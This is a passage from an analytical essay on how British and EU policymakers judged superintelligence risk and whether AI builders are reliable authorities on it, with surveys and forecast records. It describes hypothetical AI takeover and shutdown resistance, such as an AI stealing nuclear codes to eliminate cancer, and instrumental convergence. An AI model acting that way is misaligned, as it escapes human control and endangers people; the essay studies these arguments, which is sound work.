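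The peers also knew that researchers had interests at stake. AI researchers told them that the public's negative view of AI, which they blamed on Hollywood and the press, could set off a backlash that made their work harder. Witnesses compared this with the hostility to genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Other witnesses blamed the researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists often exaggerated what AI could do in order to win grants, and David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, thought it was up to researchers to get accurate stories into the press. Researchers have a reason to make AI sound powerful when they want money and harmless when they fear regulation. The peers reported both complaints but did not ask what these implied about the evidence on superintelligence.

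The peers did cite some of the worried camp's work in their report, but on other subjects. They cited a study of malicious uses of AI, by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Cambridge centre, OpenAI and others, for its warning about fraudulent emails that software tailors to each victim. They also wrote that Luke Muehlhauser had "argued convincingly" that later accounts exaggerated how wild the early forecasts of AI had been. Muehlhauser had headed MIRI and by then worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded work on AI risk. Since the peers accepted him and the institute as authorities on the history of AI and on email fraud, they cannot have thought such people generally unreliable. They more likely thought superintelligence risk was unimportant for their purposes.

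Their history of AI includes a case in which the roles were reversed, with an outsider as the sceptic and AI researchers as the enthusiasts. In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed British AI research for the Science Research Council and doubted that anyone would achieve general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, if at all. Some AI researchers objected that he was not a specialist, but he was right about the twentieth century. The complaint that a critic does not work in AI could therefore be made against people who expected too little of AI as well as those who expected too much.

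In a covering letter to the government's response, the ministers Gyimah and James (2018) called the Lords report "well-informed", and WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) described the response as broadly supportive. The government pointed to three new bodies, an AI Council, a government office for AI and a centre for data ethics, which it said would together help make Britain a world leader in AI. When the Lords debated the report that November, the minister recalled in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) that Clement-Jones had given the government a mixed scorecard but called its work a good start. The peers had also recommended a global summit on norms for AI. When Britain held one in 2023, it focused on the dangers of the most advanced systems.

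### The National AI Strategy of 2021

In 2018, British ministers welcomed a report that called the real risks of AI mundane. In September 2021, the government said in its National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. A non-aligned system is one whose goals do not match those of people, the danger that Bostrom and Russell had described.

The government acknowledged in the strategy that AGI might sound like science fiction, but said that concern about it was by no means confined to the fringes of the field. It was still appealing to what people in AI thought, but it no longer wrote as if the worry belonged to outsiders. Deferring to builders can lead a government to dismiss the worry or to take it seriously, depending on which builders it counts.

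It is not clear who persuaded the government, but existential-risk researchers were the best placed to do so. By 2021 they had better access to officials than Cotton-Barratt had in 2016. Three months before the strategy appeared, Ord and Mercer urged the government in *Future Proof* (2021) to prepare for extreme risks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had already advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. Angus Mercer, who ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks, had been a policy adviser in a cabinet minister's office.

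Their report also got sympathetic coverage. UnHerd (2021) explained the danger with an example it admitted was perhaps unrealistic, in which a powerful AI is told to rid the world of cancer. The AI might find it easier to steal nuclear codes and kill everyone than to solve the biochemistry, and either would eliminate cancer. It would also resist being switched off. The White House committee had left out this reasoning about goals in 2016.

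Martin Rees, a founder of the worried camp, was now among the legislators asking questions, as a member of a Lords committee on how Britain assesses and plans for risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists two of its staff among those who gave the committee oral evidence, one of them on technological risk. In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, the Centre described itself and the Oxford institute as "world class extreme risks policy experts" and as a reason for Britain to lead in the area. Cotton-Barratt had made the same appeal to national advantage in 2016, and the MPs had repeated it.

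None of this proves that Ord or Rees was behind the sentence about AGI. They had access and wanted a statement like it, but the AI Council, whose members came mostly from industry and universities, had also been advising the government on the strategy. Large language models had improved considerably since 2018, and officials could have noticed this on their own. The sentence also committed the government to little, since it promised to assess long-term risks but did not propose any law or limit on research to deal with them.

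### The EU's expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines. The builders included Francesca Rossi of IBM, and the philosophers included Luciano Floridi and Thomas Metzinger, who works on consciousness. Jaan Tallinn, another founder of the Cambridge centre, was also a member. The worried camp therefore helped draft the guidelines rather than only giving evidence.

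The EU expert group's draft guidelines of December 2018 included a short passage on longer-term concerns, naming artificial consciousness, machines that act as moral agents, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The group wrote that these seemed to belong to the very distant future and were very unlikely from today's perspective, but that people should keep them under review because the harm could be very great. The group acknowledged that the passage had been highly controversial among its members.

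The final guidelines of April 2019 kept a passage on longer-term concerns and still recommended regular reviews because the effects could be so large. But the examples had moved to a footnote, so readers of the main text would not learn what the concerns were. In the footnote, the group said that some people considered AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness to be examples of such concerns, while "many others believe these to be unrealistic". It did not say who the others were or give their reasons.

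Metzinger attacked the guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in the week they appeared, calling them "ethics washing". He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had spent months drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger wrote that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, had gently asked him to remove the words "non-negotiable". Then industry representatives, and others who wanted a "positive vision", insisted on cutting the phrase "red lines" as well. The published text used the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

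He also complained that the group had too few ethicists. By his count it had four, alongside 48 other members, and he compared this to designing an advanced computer with 48 philosophers and a handful of technical people. Metzinger thought that people who did not work in ethics should not write ethical guidelines, which was the reverse of Brooks's complaint about Hawking and Rees.

Metzinger was a participant with a grievance, and the account of the pressure is his own. But it is specific, and he also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, so he was not trying to discredit the whole exercise. His charge that they ignored long-term risks goes too far, because the guidelines still contained the passage on them. The dispute was not simply between philosophers and industry. Bergmann worked for a company and helped to write the red lines. Floridi, a philosopher, had argued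 in *Aeon* magazine in 2016 that truly intelligent machines were utterly implausible, and he wrote favourably about the guidelines after they came out.

Metzinger's account explains the loss of the red lines better than it explains the change to the passage on longer-term concerns. The group had already written "critical concerns" in the December draft, so the argument over "red lines" was largely finished before AGI moved to the footnote. Companies also had a stronger commercial motive to oppose the red lines, because a ban on scoring or tracking people could lose them business, while a sentence about artificial consciousness in the distant future would do them little harm beyond some unwelcome publicity. The reason given in the footnote is that many people found the scenarios unrealistic. That is a judgment about technology, on which the members who built AI would have carried weight. They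 may have been right that the date was distant. But in the draft, the group had already called the probability very low and argued for keeping watch because the harm could be very great. Calling the scenarios unrealistic does not answer that argument unless their probability is low enough to ignore.

The same group soon restored some of the red lines. Its June 2019 policy recommendations for the Commission called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals.

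## Does building AI systems make someone an authority on future ones?

The White House committee, JASON and the House of Lords all took their view of superintelligence mainly from people who build AI systems. Those people knew a great deal that philosophers did not, but whether superintelligence is dangerous depends on several questions, and building AI systems prepares someone much better for some of them than for others.

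### Five questions

1. What can current methods reach? Builders are the best judges of this, particularly those who train the most capable systems. Even they can be wrong, as many were when they gave up on neural networks.

2. When might a superintelligence arrive? Builders know the technical obstacles. The date also depends on how much money and computing power go into removing them, which economists and forecasters study too.

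3. What goals would it have? Training in machine learning helps with how a system comes to behave as it does. Decision theory, economics and philosophy help with what an agent would do if it planned well towards a lasting goal.

4. Could people control it? Builders know how their systems fail in tests. Specialists in computer security know how systems fail when something clever is working against them, and political scientists know something about whether a company or an army would switch off a machine it relied on.

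5. How much weight does a small chance of catastrophe deserve? Ethics and the economics of risk can make the options clearer, but the choice belongs to the public and its representatives. Building AI systems doesn't help with it.

Builders have one big advantage in this list, because the other questions wouldn't matter if they could show that nobody will ever build a superintelligence. They have not shown this. Jennings told MPs in 2016 that researchers did not know how to build one from current technology, but his statement covered only the technology of that time.

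When an official asks a builder whether to worry, the answer combines five judgements: whether superintelligence is possible, how soon it might arrive, whether it would be dangerous, how hard it would be to control, and how much risk is acceptable. Two builders might agree on every technical point and still give opposite answers, because one finds a 1 per cent chance of extinction intolerable and the other does not. An official who hears "I'm not worried" can't tell which of these judgements is the reason.

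### How far experience extends

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) asked why anyone should value scientists' advice on public questions before the scientists agree among themselves. They answered that scientists have relevant experience, as do some people without scientific qualifications. They distinguished three levels of expertise. People with no expertise can't hold a useful conversation with specialists. People with interactional expertise know a field's language well enough to discuss it competently without doing its work. People with contributory expertise can do the work.

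Collins and Evans's main example is a group of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. The farmers had kept sheep near a nuclear plant for decades and knew how the animals and the rainwater moved about the hills. Collins and Evans credited them with contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take the farmers' advice. The scientists should have added the farmers' knowledge to their own, which required only one group to learn to talk to the other.

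Collins and Evans also thought that scientists have no more to offer than any other citizen on technical questions outside their own specialism, and that scientists' opinions about distant fields nearly always come from "mythologies about science".

By this standard, a builder of image recognition systems is an expert on image recognition. Nobody may have contributory expertise in superintelligence, since nobody has worked on one. Those who study how to keep learning systems under control come closest, such as Armstrong and Orseau in their paper on interrupting AI systems. Most of the worried philosophers had interactional expertise in machine learning at best. But if Krueger remembers his colleagues correctly, many builders understood the argument about superintelligence no better than those philosophers understood machine learning.

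Years spent thinking about superintelligence don't by themselves make someone an expert on it. An astrologer may have a real skill that took years to learn, but Collins and Evans still excluded astrology because its methods and its practitioners' professional contacts don't overlap with those of science. In 2009, an AI researcher could reasonably have doubted whether Yudkowsky's work had much to do with computer science. By 2016, when researchers at Google were publishing on AI safety, that doubt was harder to extend to the whole subject.

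Collins and Evans also separated disputes that specialists will probably settle from disputes they may never settle. They expected medical researchers to agree eventually on whether "mad cow" disease was causing a brain disease in people. They did not expect early agreement on the long-term effects of global warming, because it is a single historical event in a very complicated system and people's decisions will change the outcome. For questions like this, they wanted experts on politics and regulation to work alongside the scientists. Superintelligence seems to be such a question, because it would arrive once and the result would depend partly on what companies and governments had done beforehand. Even by the standards of people who take expertise seriously, a panel made up almost entirely of computer scientists, like AAAI's, was missing some of the relevant experts.

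The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne described a related problem in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), that of experts who pass judgment on questions outside their own field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trespassers' success in their own field may make it harder for them to notice what they lack in another. Many important questions also span several fields, so anyone trained in only one will trespass by answering them.

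People on both sides made claims outside their own fields. Hawking, a physicist, did so when he wrote about the future of AI, and so does a philosopher who predicts how a neural network will generalise. LeCun's remark about intelligence and the desire to take over was a claim about psychology, and a builder who says that a sufficiently clever machine would be kind is making a claim about moral philosophy. None of them is wrong for that reason, but their achievements in their own fields are not enough reason to believe them on these points.

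### Practice and feedback

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein had different views of expert judgment. Kahneman was known for documenting how often it goes wrong, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the expert works in an environment regular enough to learn from and has had the opportunity to learn its patterns through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. A poker player, for example, can't know the next card but can learn which bets pay off over time. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, set much the same conditions for acquiring any expertise through experience.

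Builders meet these conditions in their daily work. They train a system, test it and often find out within days whether it does what they hoped. Over years of this work, Brooks and others learned how hard it is to turn a good demonstration into a product. But no builder has had feedback on a machine more capable than people at almost everything. A builder who feels that such a machine wouldn't cause trouble is relying on experience with machines that couldn't have caused that sort of trouble. The feeling may still be right, but the builder can't judge that from its strength, because people can be very confident in areas where they have never had the chance to learn.

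Philosophers have had no feedback on superintelligent machines either. Bostrom could reply that he offered arguments anyone can check step by step, not intuitions. This is true of the claim that high ability can go with almost any goal. But when he assumed that programmers could give a real system a stable, overwhelming final goal, he relied on his sense of what is plausible, and he had less experience to base it on than a builder has. The lack of feedback is therefore a reason to trust both camps less, especially whichever is more confident.

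Mizrahi draws a broader conclusion in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts judging under uncertainty are not much more likely than novices to be right and have much the same biases. This is not true of every subject, since mechanics plainly know more than novices about repairing cars. If it were, officials would have no reason to consult either builders or philosophers. Kahneman and Klein's conditions explain why a mechanic deserves more trust than someone predicting the distant future.

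### The case for deferring to builders

People who build AI systems have seen many of them fail, and much of what they have learned is hard to put into words. They know that a trained program often stops working when the lighting changes or a sentence is worded strangely, while someone who has only read about machine learning may imagine a program that pursues its objective relentlessly in every situation. AAAI's representatives had this experience in mind when they told MPs that the danger was AI being too dumb.

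It is also a reason to doubt the philosophers' picture of an intelligent agent. Bostrom's argument about resources and shutdown concerns an agent that plans well towards a lasting goal. Economists can work out how a perfectly rational shopper would behave, but actual shoppers don't behave that way. Field quotes the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who says engineers start from problems that existing systems have, including small ones that seem likely to grow. Philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems, and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for any current system. If real systems never come close to that limit, the philosophers have been studying systems that will never exist.

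In a later survey of sceptical arguments by Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean, the computer scientist Michael Littman applies the same thought to safety research, comparing it to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". This is a better objection than Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, because it doesn't depend on superintelligence being far away. To design an airbag, an engineer has to know where the passenger sits and how fast the car goes. Yampolskiy and Ambartsoumean answer that researchers had already published a good deal on AI safety, but that doesn't show that any of it would work on a machine of unknown design. They also answer that AI systems are already in use, so people can work on safety and capability together. This second answer is more convincing, and it gives builders a central part in safety work.

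Deferring to practitioners also lets officials screen out cranks quickly. Officials hear many more alarming predictions than they have time to examine, and most are false. Asking the people who do the work will usually give officials a better answer than they could reach alone. This rule would have helped Edinburgh reject phrenology. It will sometimes filter out a correct warning, but so will any rule strict enough to be useful. However, officials who adopt it have to apply it consistently, which means also listening to Stuart Russell, who qualifies as a practitioner as easily as Etzioni or Ng.

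Ignoring builders can also be fatal. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) retells the story of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had foreseen that the seals might fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. NASA officials were scornful, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

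Price helped to found the Cambridge centre on existential risk and is not a partisan of AI builders, but his example of the Thiokol engineers is a strong argument for listening to them. He acknowledged one difference, that the engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted. They therefore understood it better than anyone yet understands a superintelligence.

### The case against

The main reason to distrust AI builders' judgment about superintelligence is that they have never been able to test it against a real one. They also have a personal interest in the answer. Yampolskiy points out that an AI researcher's reputation, funding and sometimes stock options depend on development continuing without much interference, and he compares the industry's assurances to those of tobacco companies. The comparison is unfair to researchers who believe what they say, but self-interest can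 affect their judgment too.

A study of cancer drugs gives some idea of how large the effect can be. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a philosopher's analysis of how laypeople should choose between authorities, reports that 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those that drug companies paid for. The companies may have chosen better drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Goldman considered a bias shared by a whole field more serious than one person's, because the colleagues a layperson would ask for a second opinion have it too.

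Groups that warned about superintelligence also had interests, since MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute attracted donations and attention partly because people feared what they described. Governments in 2016 were unlikely to overlook this, because the professional societies had told them that the people who were worried were celebrities and non-experts, but officials less often asked what the societies themselves stood to lose.

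The remaining objection is that many builders didn't know the argument they were rejecting. Krueger's recollections and the thin AAAI and Stanford reports suggest this, and researchers have tried to measure it in one survey.

#### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's thesis that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to seek resources and resist being shut down.

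Field writes in the paper's abstract that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of the term "instrumental convergence". In the results section, however, 21 per cent is the share who said they knew the idea well or knew "a fair amount" about it. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the remaining 16 per cent knew a little. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of it. It is still striking that most of the experts knew almost nothing about a term for one of the main steps in the argument.

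They may have known the idea without the term. About 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI systems, which is close to what Bostrom claims. Specialists also don't know every term in their own field. In the same survey, 41 per cent were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard kind of statistical model.

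Field found that people who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so knowing the term would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their human supervisors. Of those who knew that idea well, 15 per cent thought people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

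Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. An experiment in the survey could have supported this, but opinions hardly changed. Participants rated a set of statements, read a short passage chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was by Russell on the danger of misaligned goals, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, Russell's explanation should have changed some minds. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also read for only a few minutes, which is too short to learn much about the research.

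The sample has other weaknesses. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and people already interested in AI safety may have been the most willing to do so. Around a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field carried out the survey. As a group they were very worried and knew the safety terms well, so they may account for a good part of the correlation.

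The survey can't show that learning the argument would make builders worried. It does provide some evidence that a person can publish AI research without having studied why anyone fears superintelligence, so a researcher's job title is a poor guide to whether they have. The most concerned participants, however, were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

### Are safety researchers the right experts?

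Yampolskiy classes many of the AI researchers who doubt the risk as "wrong experts" because most AI researchers don't work on safety. He argues that someone who knows everything about cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits, and that a programmer is not automatically a specialist in computer security. He is equally dismissive of business executives and psychologists who comment on AI risk, which would disqualify Musk as well as several of the sceptics.

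The analogy is a good argument against assuming that anyone who builds AI must know whether it is safe, but a weaker reason to defer to AI safety researchers instead. Specialists in emergency exits have learned from real fires, and building inspectors can check their designs. Nobody yet has comparable experience with the superintelligent systems Yampolskiy has in mind.

Safety researchers also chose their subject. Someone who concludes at 25 that the risk is negligible is unlikely to spend a career on it, so a poll of the field would find most researchers worried even if the worry were baseless, just as nearly all astrologers believe in astrology. Yampolskiy appeals to a "scientific consensus" within the AI safety community, but agreement among people who joined because they already agreed is weak evidence. According to Field, Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent,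 far higher than the figures most AI researchers gave in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

Safety researchers are still the people most likely to know the arguments about superintelligence risk and the attempts to answer them, so officials should want to hear from them. Officials should also want to hear from builders who have studied the same arguments and rejected them.

### What an official can check

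An official who can't follow the technical arguments is not helpless. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own view and against the other
- whether further experts agree with one side or the other
- what others who can assess expertise think of them, including the qualifications they have awarded
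- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record of being right

A layperson can learn from a debate between experts without being able to judge their premises. If one expert answers all of the other's evidence and gets no answer to their own, the first probably knows the subject better. Dafoe and Russell made a similar complaint about Etzioni, saying that he had replied to Bostrom's survey without addressing Bostrom's reasoning. But Goldman warned that practised debaters can look better informed than they are. Because philosophers argue professionally, one may win a debate against a roboticist who is right.

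An official can infer from someone's qualifications that other specialists think they have mastered the field's methods. An AAAI fellowship is excellent evidence that someone has contributed to AI, but it was never meant to certify their judgment about human extinction.

Whether an official should treat AI builders as experts on superintelligence depends on what such an expert would have to know. Goldman requires an expert in the full sense to have a substantial body of true beliefs about the subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. Nobody can demonstrate that they have such beliefs about machines that don't exist. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and arguments, and who holds which view. Bostrom and Russell were experts on superintelligence risk in this weaker sense, but a builder who had never read the arguments was not, no matter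 how many systems they had built.

Goldman thought that experts' past records might be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. A layperson who sees an astronomer repeatedly get such predictions right has good reason to believe the next one. By the time anyone could check a forecast about superintelligence, it might be too late to act on it. But officials can check how well builders, philosophers and forecasters have predicted the AI systems that already exist.

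#### Counting heads

Counting the experts on each side can mislead, as Goldman showed with a little probability theory. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's thousand disciples add no evidence if they would agree whether or not the guru was right.

Few AI researchers had investigated superintelligence for themselves, though many of them enjoy correcting each other. Those who had absorbed the field's general view that it was science fiction were repeating that view when they gave it to a pollster.

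In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) argues that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. There are certainly possible exceptions. A young researcher might adopt a senior colleague's opinion because that colleague has usually been right, which gives an outsider some evidence of the colleague's reliability. Even so, a hundred opinions formed this way are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations.

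### What a builder's reassurance is worth

A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would be dangerous, then asks the builders, who answer as a group that there is no danger. Suppose also that if there is no danger, there is an 80 per cent chance that they would say so. The chance is below 100 per cent because people sometimes worry about harmless things.

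The official still needs to know how likely the builders would be to say "no danger" if there were danger. Suppose 1,000 officials are in this position, and 100 of them face danger while 900 do not. Builders correctly reassure 720 of the 900 who are safe. If builders would also reassure an official with probability 0.6 when there is danger, they falsely reassure 60 of the 100 who face it. Since 60 of the 780 reassurances are false, an official who hears one should lower the estimate of danger from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent.

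If the builders are better at recognising danger, and would call a dangerous system safe with a probability of only 0.2, 20 of their 740 reassurances are false. The estimate then falls to 2.7 per cent.

| Chance that builders say "no danger" when there is none | Chance that they say it when there is danger | Official's estimate after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 7.7% |
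| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.7% |

The builders' authority is the difference between the first two columns. In the top row, they would say the same thing whatever the truth was, so the official learns nothing from them, however skilled they are as engineers.

Goldman used the same kind of calculation, in which arguments about expertise change the number in the middle column. A financial interest in the answer raises it, as does never having read the argument. Knowing from experience how systems fail lowers it. The number also depends on the question. It might be about 0.2 for builders asked whether current methods will produce a superintelligence within five years, but close to 0.8 for a builder asked whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off who has not thought about it.

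An official who lowers their estimate of the risk when builders offer reassurance has to raise it, to be consistent, when builders refuse to offer any. With the figures in the middle row, a refusal would raise the estimate from 10 to about 18 per cent, and with those in the bottom row, to about 31 per cent.

The example also shows how much independence matters. Suppose the official asks 17 builders separately, as many people as wrote the Stanford report, and all say there is no danger. If each has investigated independently, with the probabilities in the middle row, the estimate falls from 10 per cent to about 1 in 1,200. If 16 are repeating the first, it falls only to 7.7 per cent. The real situation would be somewhere in between, and the official would have to guess where.

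### How low is low enough?

Even 2.7 per cent is a high probability for a catastrophe. Price argues that dismissing a catastrophic risk requires much stronger evidence than raising it, because a missed catastrophe does much more harm than a false alarm. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they treat many patients for suspected heart attacks they turn out not to have had, because sending home a real case is much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong evidence before they convict, because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Price was criticizing the journal *Nature*, whose editors had written in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive. He thought they couldn't possibly have had the expertise to be so sure.

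He suggested commercial aviation as a safety standard, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He considered this a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might end the species. If an official initially estimated the risk at 10 per cent, reassurance from builders could lower that to 1 in 10 million only if they were about a million times less likely to say "no danger" when there was danger than when there was none, and no group of experts is that reliable about anything so new.

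This is also the problem with the standard. If no reassurance could be good enough, the official's initial guess decides the matter, and the 10 per cent in the example had no basis. Someone could invent a disaster, claim that it would kill everyone and demand that others prove it has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny. He adds that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. But then the official must decide whose probabilities to believe, which deferring to experts was supposed to settle.

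False alarms also do harm. Horvitz, for example, worried that they would delay bringing AI into hospitals. Price's principle is therefore much more convincing as a reason to investigate a risk than as a reason to ban a technology. Investigation costs little, and a government can fund research on controlling advanced AI while still thinking that superintelligence will probably be harmless. JASON could have recommended such research to the Pentagon without calling anyone uninformed.

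## How well builders, philosophers and forecasters have predicted AI

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best evidence a layperson can get. People have been predicting AI's future since the 1950s, and some of the dates they gave have passed. Nearly all the checkable predictions are about capability, meaning what AI systems would be able to do and when. Predictions of danger are mostly unresolved, and someone who was right about capability may still be a poor judge of danger.

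### Ninety-five dated predictions

The White House committee based some of its doubts about timing on *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI reviewed past predictions. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and kept the 95 that included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the year with a 50 per cent chance if the forecaster gave one.

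Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting when AI will arrive. They listed the conditions under which experts judge well, much like Kahneman and Klein's, and found that this task clearly met only one of them, that people expect and tolerate some errors. They also distinguished "grind", which is large but familiar work, from "insight", which requires new ideas. Managers can estimate fairly well how long a job like finishing a video game will take, because it is mostly grind. Mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody can predict when a new idea will come. If human-level AI needs new ideas, its builders will have the same difficulty predicting when it will arrive.

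The data seemed to confirm this. Experts often disagreed with each other by 50 years. About 34 per cent of expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39 per cent of non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the joke that AI researchers always expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They concluded that nobody counted as an expert on when AI would arrive. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, they again judged experts unreliable about dates.

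A spreadsheet error undermined Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts did no better than anyone else, which would have given officials no reason to ask builders when AGI would arrive. Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). The spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person made their prediction, in which "expert authority" could mean an expert's unexplained hunch or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

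AI Impacts had already sorted the same predictions by the predictors' occupations. The table combines median dates for predictions made since 2000, from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, with percentages that Armstrong calculated after Grace's correction.

| Group | Median year for human-level AI | Predicted it 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
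| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, and an official who listened to AI researchers instead of futurists would have heard a date about 20 years later. The table can't show who was right, because none of the median dates has arrived. AGI researchers may have been optimistic because they knew more, or because people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it.

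Armstrong and Sotala also found that predictions of the same event were spread over a century, and this finding did not depend on the faulty column. Most of those predictions must be badly wrong, whoever made them.

The collection is also a poor guide to what the profession as a whole believed, because its predictions come from people who chose to publish a date. Its few predictions from before 1980 were mostly too early. But the poll that Donald Michie reported in 1973, which Armstrong and Sotala counted as a single prediction, suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. Herbert Simon's overconfidence about chess, which the White House committee used as a warning, may therefore have been typical of researchers who made public predictions, but not of their colleagues.

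### Four surveys of published researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts took part in a survey of researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the survey with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported a third survey, which drew on six conferences and journals. Researchers answered a fourth in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, when Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarised them for Hungarian readers.

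The surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence", as Müller and Bostrom had, but defined it much more strictly. Machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply than people, whereas Müller and Bostrom had required only that they carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The surveys instead asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the answers from the first three surveys.

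| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance of machines doing every task by | Even chance of machines being able to do every occupation by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016 the typical AI researcher thought machines that could do every task were 45 years away. By the end of 2024 the estimate had fallen to 18 years. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and the predicted date moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts had also widened its pool of researchers, which could account for part of the change, but the date moved another five years earlier in the next survey, which drew researchers from the same six venues.

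Nobody can yet say which survey was closest. But if the researchers of 2024 were right, those of 2016 predicted a date almost 20 years too late, and the White House relied on the profession's opinion in 2016. The researchers of 2024 may also have given too much weight to recent successes. Their forecast of 18 years falls within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found common among failed predictions. The earlier surveys gave 45, 38 and 24 years, though, so researchers have not simply repeated the same answer.

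#### Tasks and occupations

The two columns of dates are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every survey it was at least 56 years later.

According to Portfolio, Grace and her colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. They asked when automation would be possible, not when anyone would adopt it, so the answers shouldn't have depended on whether society would let a machine be a priest or a judge. AI Impacts assigns different versions of its questions at random, so the people asked about occupations are unlikely to have been more sceptical than the others. More likely, researchers don't have a settled opinion about the date and form one when asked.

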